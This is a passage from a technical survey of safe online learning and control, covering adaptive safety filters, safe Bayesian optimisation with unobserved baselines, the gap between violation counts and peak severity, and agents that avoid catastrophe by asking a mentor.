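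The usual filter intervenes when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold, but Huriot and colleagues adapt the threshold. After each step, they compare the estimate with an updated one based on the next image. The indicator is 1 if the first estimate was too high by more than the current buffer.

This indicator records only failed predictions. The true state is hidden, and the updated estimate also relies on the neural network, so a mistake that persists from one image to the next can go unrecorded even when the car hits an obstacle. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "soft". In the long run, the task controller acts and the learned value then falls below the required level on at most a fraction α of all steps. If α = 0.2 and the cautious policy is in control half the time, the value could fall below that level on up to 40% of the task controller's own steps.

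The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles, with a target of 0.2 and 16 runs per setting. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the learned value was too low at an average of 2.4 of 612 steps, compared with 3.4 of 599 for the best fixed threshold found and 17.8 of 607 without a filter.

The other test was a harder driving task from Safety-Gymnasium, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps and a target of 0.1. The averages per run were:

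| Controller | Steps with a negative learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold | 19.9 | 0.80 |

With the adaptive filter, the car took one-seventh as many low-value steps as with the fixed threshold, but it reached about 30% fewer goals. It lost most of its task performance with either filter. In both tests, the same learned value controlled the filter and determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the figures don't show how often the car hit something.

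### Trials with an unobserved baseline

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best setting of a system, such as a chemical process, by running one trial at a time while satisfying a safety constraint. A statistical model predicts the constraint value for each untested setting and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The search considers only settings whose predicted value would still be safe if it were some number of standard deviations lower.

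In 2024, Yunchuan Zhang, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone used adaptive conformal inference to choose that number. It rises after each violation and falls slowly otherwise. The experimenter observes the constraint value after every trial, so in their basic setting the indicator records a real violation. They set an internal target below the chosen one so that the violation rate is within the chosen target at the end of a finite run. With a chosen target of 0.1, a step size of 0.5 and no initial caution, the internal target is 0.097 for 1,000 trials and 0.041 for 50.

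*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends this to constraints that compare each trial with a baseline. In a medical study, for example, a new drug should not leave a patient much worse off than the standard treatment would have. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the standard treatment, so the method uses earlier data to compute an upper limit that this outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. The indicator is 1 if the new drug's result is worse than this limit by more than a tolerance.

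The indicator therefore records a perceived violation, which may be a false alarm because the limit is deliberately high. A real violation can also go unnoticed if the unobserved outcome was above the limit. Avery and colleagues allow for unnoticed violations by lowering the target. To keep the real rate at 5% with ε = 1%, they aim for a perceived rate of about 4%. With four unobserved quantities, each with ε = 1%, the target falls to about 1%. The calculation requires that the earlier data represent the new patients, or that the experimenter can reweight them correctly.

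Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, film ratings and synthetic data. The rate of perceived violations stayed below the target, and only a few of those violations were real. With ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the rate was far above the target. They stress that controlling the violation rate is not enough on its own for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

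### Errors in bursts

A bound on the average allows misses to cluster. The update rule limits how much they can cluster, because the telescoping argument applies to any stretch of the run. In a stretch of k steps, the number of misses differs from αk by at most (D + η)/η, which is 21 for D = 1 and η = 0.05. With a target of α = 0.1, there can be up to 31 misses in 100 steps, or 23 in a row. At 10 steps per second, 23 steps take 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 46 metres.

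Low regret over the whole run has a similar weakness. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of scores that are 1 in the first half of a run and 100 in the second. A buffer that suits the whole run can be wrong for one of the halves. Their algorithm combines many learners, each active for a limited period, and keeps regret within 15D√(k(ln T + 1)) in every stretch of k steps. For T = 10,000 and a target of 0.1, this bound is less than the largest possible loss over the stretch only when k exceeds about 2,800, so the guarantee is of little use for short bursts. In their experiments on time series and image classification, though, the algorithm achieved better coverage over short windows than earlier methods.

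Liang and colleagues instead test for changes and recalibrate the buffer when recent misses are too frequent or too rare. If the distribution of scores changes N times over T steps, the regret in coverage is of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 200 for three changes in 10,000 steps. Their theory requires independent data, but in a closed loop each state depends on the previous ones, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

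### The cost of a positive target

The method bounds the miss rate from below as well as above, so it also prevents misses from becoming too rare. If every score is 0.5 and the buffer starts at 1, the buffer shrinks for about 100 steps until it drops below 0.5. From then on, about one step in ten is a miss, although a constant buffer of 0.5 would never have missed. Whether these extra misses are violations depends on how close the task pushes the system to the boundary.

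With a target of 0, the buffer never shrinks. It grows by η after each miss, and misses become impossible once it reaches D. For D = 1, η = 0.05 and an initial buffer of 0, there are at most 20 misses, however long the run. If every violation is a miss, the same limit applies to violations, and it doesn't require a set of candidate models. The drawback is that the buffer may grow to its largest size and stay there, even if the large errors happened only at the start.

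### When no action is cautious enough

A forecaster can always avoid a miss by predicting that anything may happen. The equivalent in control is an action that stays safe however wrong the prediction is. For Avery and colleagues, this action is the standard treatment, which satisfies the constraint by definition. Wu and colleagues assume that some permitted input meets the current buffer at every state the system can reach, and suggest emergency braking or hovering as that input. Huriot and colleagues hand control to the cautious policy, but do not prove that it is safe.

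If no such action exists, the outcome depends on what the indicator records. Suppose it records real violations, the target is 10%, and gusts of wind cause violations at 20% of steps whatever the controller does. With η = 0.05, the buffer grows without limit, by an average of 0.005 per step, and the violation rate stays at 20%.

If the indicator records failed predictions, the feedback can make the controller less cautious after a violation. Suppose the buffer is 0.5, but the best available action has a predicted margin of only 0.1, and the real margin is −0.1. The system has left the safe set, but the prediction was wrong by only 0.2, which is within the buffer. The indicator therefore stays at 0, and the controller becomes slightly less cautious. The same can happen with the car that is 10 metres from the stop line and needs 25 metres to brake, because it will cross the line even if its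 predictions are perfectly accurate.

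## What a small violation count leaves open: peak size and irreversible harm

A violation count doesn't measure how far outside the safe set the system goes. A limit on the average severity doesn't fully solve this problem, because an average over 10,000 steps can stay low even if one step is very bad. If that step destroys the machine, later safe steps can't undo the damage.

### The smallest peak that any controller can guarantee

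In the one-dimensional example, a controller that knows a keeps the state within 1. Ho asks how small a peak the best controller can guarantee if it knows only that a is in [−Δ, Δ]. The answer is exactly

smallest worst-case peak = 1 + Δ

No controller can guarantee a peak below 1 + Δ. As in the attack on the midpoint controller, the adversary uses the first disturbance to push the state to a size of at least 1, which reveals nothing about a. After the controller chooses its next input, the adversary picks a = Δ or a = −Δ, whichever gives a·x(1) the same sign as that input, and adds a disturbance of size 1 with that sign. The next state has a size of at least 1 + Δ. Even if the controller chooses its inputs at random, the expected peak is at least 1 + Δ.

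The midpoint controller achieves this value because a large state also greatly narrows the range of possible values of a. Suppose the interval of possible values has length L before a step. Ho shows that the next state's size times the new interval length is at most L. The new midpoint is wrong by at most half the new length, so the following state is at most L/2 + 1 in size. Since L never exceeds 2Δ, this bound is at most 1 + Δ. Ho also attacked the controller numerically for values of Δ from 0.25 to 500, and the state's size never exceeded 1 + Δ.

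The smallest peak depends on the width of the range for a, not on its location. It is 6 whether a is between −5 and 5 or between 100 and 110. The second system is far more unstable, but the controller can cancel the known part, 105·x, exactly. The smallest peak also depends on the starting state. With a between −5 and 5, starting at 10 instead of 0 raises it to 51.

Other common designs have larger peaks. These are Ho's results for Δ = 5:

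| Controller | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Assumes the midpoint of the interval | 6 |
| Assumes the midpoint, but adds a test input of 1 at the first step | 11 |
| Assumes the possible value closest to 0 | At least 9 |
| Assumes an endpoint of the interval | At least 19 |
| Learns for a finite time, then keeps a fixed rule | At least 11 |

The peak of the last design is infinite if its test inputs at state 0 never exceed 1. The adversary can then cancel every test input with a disturbance, so the state stays at 0 until the controller commits to a fixed rule without having learned anything.

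### Fewer violations but a larger peak

A designer who looks only at the violation count may still find a test input, or *probe*, attractive. Suppose Δ is 5, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1, and the midpoint controller adds a probe of 11 at the first step. This moves the state to between 10 and 12, so the next transition confines the value of a to an interval of width at most 0.2. By Ho's inequality, the state can be outside the safe set at steps 1, 2 and 3 but not after that.

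The controller with the probe therefore has at most three violations, while an adversary can force five on the controller without it. However, the probe raises the worst-case peak from 6 to 61. The adversary reaches 61 with a = 5 and disturbances of 1. Ranking the controllers by worst-case violation count would favour the one with the probe, despite its much larger peak.

### Low violation regret with an unbounded peak

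Ho proves that violation regret can grow very slowly while the peak has no limit. Ho adds probes to the midpoint controller at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with sizes that grow without limit. The comparator knows a and never violates the constraint.

Each probe pushes the state far outside the safe set, but the large state also gives very precise information about a. The controller can then bring the state back almost at once, and each probe causes at most three violations. The regret after T steps is therefore at most

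constant + 3 × log₂ T

where the constant covers violations up to the end of the first probe. At T = 10,000 there have been 13 probes, which add at most 39 violations. At T = 1,000,000 there have been 19, which add at most 57. If the first probe is 200 and each one is twice the last, the nineteenth is more than 52 million. Spacing the probes further apart, at times 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, reduces the regret to order log log T.

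Nobody would build this controller. Yet its violation rate tends to 0 and its regret is far below √T in the long run, so a designer who knew only those two facts would have no reason to reject it.

A finite bound on the number of violations also doesn't limit their size. With Δ = 5, suppose the midpoint controller adds a single probe of size 16/|x| at the first step where the state is not 0. By the same reasoning as before, it has at most three violations in any run. But the adversary can make the first nonzero state arbitrarily small, which makes the probe arbitrarily large. For example, if that state is 0.001, the probe has size 16,000.

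### A low peak with high regret

Ho also proves a result in the other direction, but with a different cost. Instead of the indicator loss, the cost at each step is |x|, the size of the state. Take the earlier run in which a is 1 and a single disturbance, now of size 1/(Δ + 1), leaves the midpoint controller's state where it is forever. The comparator returns the state to 0 after one step. The regret is

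(T − 1)/(Δ + 1)

For Δ = 5 and T = 10,000, this is about 1,667. The regret grows in proportion to T even though the controller has the best possible worst-case peak and the state rests at 1/6, well inside the safe set.

Under the indicator loss, this run has zero regret, and the midpoint controller's regret is bounded in every other run too. The two halves of Ho's proposition therefore concern regret under different losses, which might suggest that the conflict comes from switching between them.

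Ho replies that when the cost is |x| alone, a controller can have regret of order at most √T and still have an unbounded peak. This happens if it probes at times that keep doubling, with probe sizes that grow like the square root of the time. This probing controller has lower regret than the midpoint controller when the cost is |x|, but higher regret when the cost is the indicator loss. The midpoint controller has the smaller peak in both cases.

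This answers the objection for the cost |x|. For the indicator loss, the second half, that a low peak does not guarantee few violations, needs a different controller, because the midpoint controller has both. With Δ = 5, a wasteful controller can follow the midpoint rule until it knows a to within 0.1, then aim for a state of 3 instead of 0. Its worst-case peak is still 6, the best possible, but the state is outside |x| ≤ 1.1 at every step after the switch. So neither a low violation count nor a low peak implies the other.

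### The limits of the scalar result

Ho's exact value applies to one state variable, a constant a and adversarial disturbances. For n state variables, the smallest peak is conjectured to grow like Δ^n, which is more than 15,000 for Δ = 5 and n = 6, ignoring constants. Ho also acknowledges that the best controller may probe if the objective is an accumulated quadratic cost instead of the peak. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no controller can guarantee a finite peak against it.

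The result also assumes that the input carries no penalty and has no limit. In the worst run for Δ = 5, the midpoint controller needs an input of −30 to bring the state back from 6. If the motor can only supply 20, the state goes from 6 to 10, then 30, then 130, even without further disturbances. With the same motor and no disturbances, the system can recover from any state below 5. The size of the first violation can therefore determine whether the violation count stays at 1 or grows forever.

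### Bounding the count and the peak together

The general method of Ho and colleagues comes with a bound on the peak as well as the finite bound on violations. It requires that if the selected parameter is a distance d from the true one, the next state has size at most

α × d × (size of the state) + β

for some constants α and β. Both constants are 1 in the one-dimensional example.

As in the proof of the violation bound, the latest transition could have come from a system with the newly selected parameter. On that system, the controller's error would have been exactly the distance that the selection has just moved. If m(t) is α times this distance, then:

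size of next state ≤ m(t) × (size of state) + β

The state can therefore keep growing only while the selection keeps moving. The total of all the m(t) is at most αγ × diam(K), where γ is the selector's competitive ratio. Since m is never more than e^(m−1), the product of n successive values is at most e^(αγ × diam(K) − n). Adding up the effects of the starting state and all the disturbances gives the theorem:

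size of x(t) ≤ e^(αγ × diam(K)) × (e^(−t) × size of x(0) + 1.58β)

The number 1.58 is e/(e − 1), rounded. This bound holds for the same controller as the bound on violations, and an engineer can compare it with the largest state that the machine can survive. The difficulty is that it grows exponentially with the uncertainty. For the midpoint controller, γ is 1 and the diameter is 2Δ:

| Δ | Smallest possible peak | General bound |
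|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 6 | About 35,000 |
| 10 | 11 | About 770 million |

Part of the gap comes from a loose estimate of how far the selection moves. Ho shows that the midpoint moves by at most Δ in total, instead of 2Δ, which lowers the general bound for Δ = 5 to about 235.

The choice of selector becomes critical with more unknown parameters because γ is in the exponent. For ten parameters, a diameter of 2 and α = β = 1, the Steiner point gives a bound of about 35,000 for a run that starts at 0. Projection, with its ratio of 2.8 million, gives a bound with more than two million digits. If the consistent sets are not convex, the packing number, which already made the violation bound enormous, replaces the exponent.

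Multiplying a bound on the number of violations by a bound on their peak severity gives a bound on the cumulative violation. For Δ = 5 and the safe set |x| ≤ 1.1, the midpoint controller has at most nine violations, each with a severity of at most 4.9, so the cumulative violation is at most 44.1. If the only available peak bound were 35,000, this limit would be more than 300,000.

### When the first failure ends the run

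A bound on the peak doesn't help if any failure is fatal. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of destroying the system. If the system could be replaced after each failure, T = 10,000 steps would produce 100 failures on average. That is √T, which a sublinear regret bound would allow. But the chance that one system survives all 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about e^(−100).

If p(t) is the risk of failure at step t, given survival so far, the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the terms 1 − p(t). This product is at most e^(−R), where R is the sum of the risks. A total risk of 1 therefore leaves at most a 37% chance of survival, however the risk is spread over the run. The average risk per step can tend to 0 while the system is almost certain to fail, so survival is likely only if the total risk is small.

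One response is to keep adding up losses but set the loss for a catastrophe at, say, 10^20 times the largest ordinary reward. But ordinary regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of the losses. For 10,000 episodes and 100 controllers, the bound for Exp3 was about 1,000 with losses between 0 and 1. With the new range it is about 10^23, which is the loss from a thousand catastrophes.

A learner can limit the range of its losses if it can check an action before using it, for example in a simulator or with a human reviewer. Each check takes one step and earns no reward. The learner checks an action with probability proportional to the action's expected loss from catastrophe, and always checks it if that loss exceeds a cap z. It never uses an action whose expected loss is above the cap, so it can record that loss as z without hiding any real damage. If z is T^(1/6), where T is the number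 of steps, running Exp3 on the capped losses gives regret and a number of checks that are both of order T^(5/6), however bad the catastrophe is. For a million steps, z is 10 and the learner makes about 100,000 checks, ignoring constants.

This method needs at least one action with no catastrophic risk, which a drone in flight may not have. It also needs an estimate of each action's risk before the learner acts, and producing these estimates is much of the safety problem. They must never be too low, and their total can exceed the true total by at most a constant factor.

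### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply survival chances instead of adding losses. At each step, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, such as a human driver, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run, and the regret is:

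mentor's survival chance − agent's survival chance

This regret can never exceed 1, so a bound of √T or even 1 adds no information. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average per step, to tend to 0 as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in longer runs. They also require the number of questions to be sublinear in T, so that the agent depends less on the mentor over time.

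The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. It can't learn by trial and error, because any untried action might be fatal.

The agent needs some link between situations to learn about one from another. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a different input, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance has to be defined so that the two spots are far apart.

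### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has worst-case regret tending to 1. Their construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1, gives the agent two possible actions, and divides the inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the risk of the other rises from 0 at the edges to a small maximum in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

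For example, suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, and there are 10,000 sections. With L = 1, the wrong action has a risk of at most 0.00005, and 0.000025 on average. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. About 900,000 steps fall in those sections, and the agent chooses wrongly at about half of them. Its total risk is therefore about 450,000 × 0.000025, or 11.25, which gives it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor always survives.

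As the run gets longer, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. The agent then either keeps asking at a rate that does not fall to 0 or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe in this example results from many mistakes, none of which is very dangerous on its own.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

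The outcome is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that the agent could learn in ordinary online learning. This means either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues combines two rules:

1. It runs a version of Hedge to predict the mentor's action, asking at random times to get feedback.
2. It also asks whenever the present input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, took the predicted action.

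Hedge uses an indicator loss that is 1 if the predicted action differs from the mentor's. The first rule therefore limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the extra risk from each one. For inputs with one feature, L = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most about 0.0001, for a total of about 0.01. All figures here ignore constants and logarithms. The number of mistakes grows with T, but the risk per mistake shrinks faster.

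The second rule works only because of local generalisation. Without it, a single wrong action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The paper proves that this is impossible with a sublinear number of questions, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

The guarantee is also weak when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 1% risk at every step, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about e^(−100), so even an agent that is certain to fail has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They also prove that the agent's total risk exceeds the mentor's by an amount that tends to 0, which is informative even when the mentor is poor.

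### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, like a car that never leaves its parking space. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures reward as well. Its agent gets a single run with no resets, and some actions may permanently prevent it from reaching good states.

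The paper illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is 0 forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor separately from the same starting state, as Hazan and colleagues do with their comparator, so an agent that chooses Hell has regret T − 1.

They prove that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof treats any change in where the system goes next as a possible catastrophe. If the agent's action gives a different next state from the mentor's with probability p, it can lose at most all the remaining reward, so the expected loss is at most about pT. Adding up these losses gives:

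regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × bound on total extra risk

The factor T + 1 is another reason the total risk has to tend to 0. If its bound were only a constant, the regret in reward could grow in proportion to T.

With n features, the final bounds on reward regret and on the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For one feature and a million steps, both are about 32,000. With ten features, they are about 530,000, so the agent may ask for help at more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" and suggest that data collected before the run could improve them. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it relies on exact distances between states. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.
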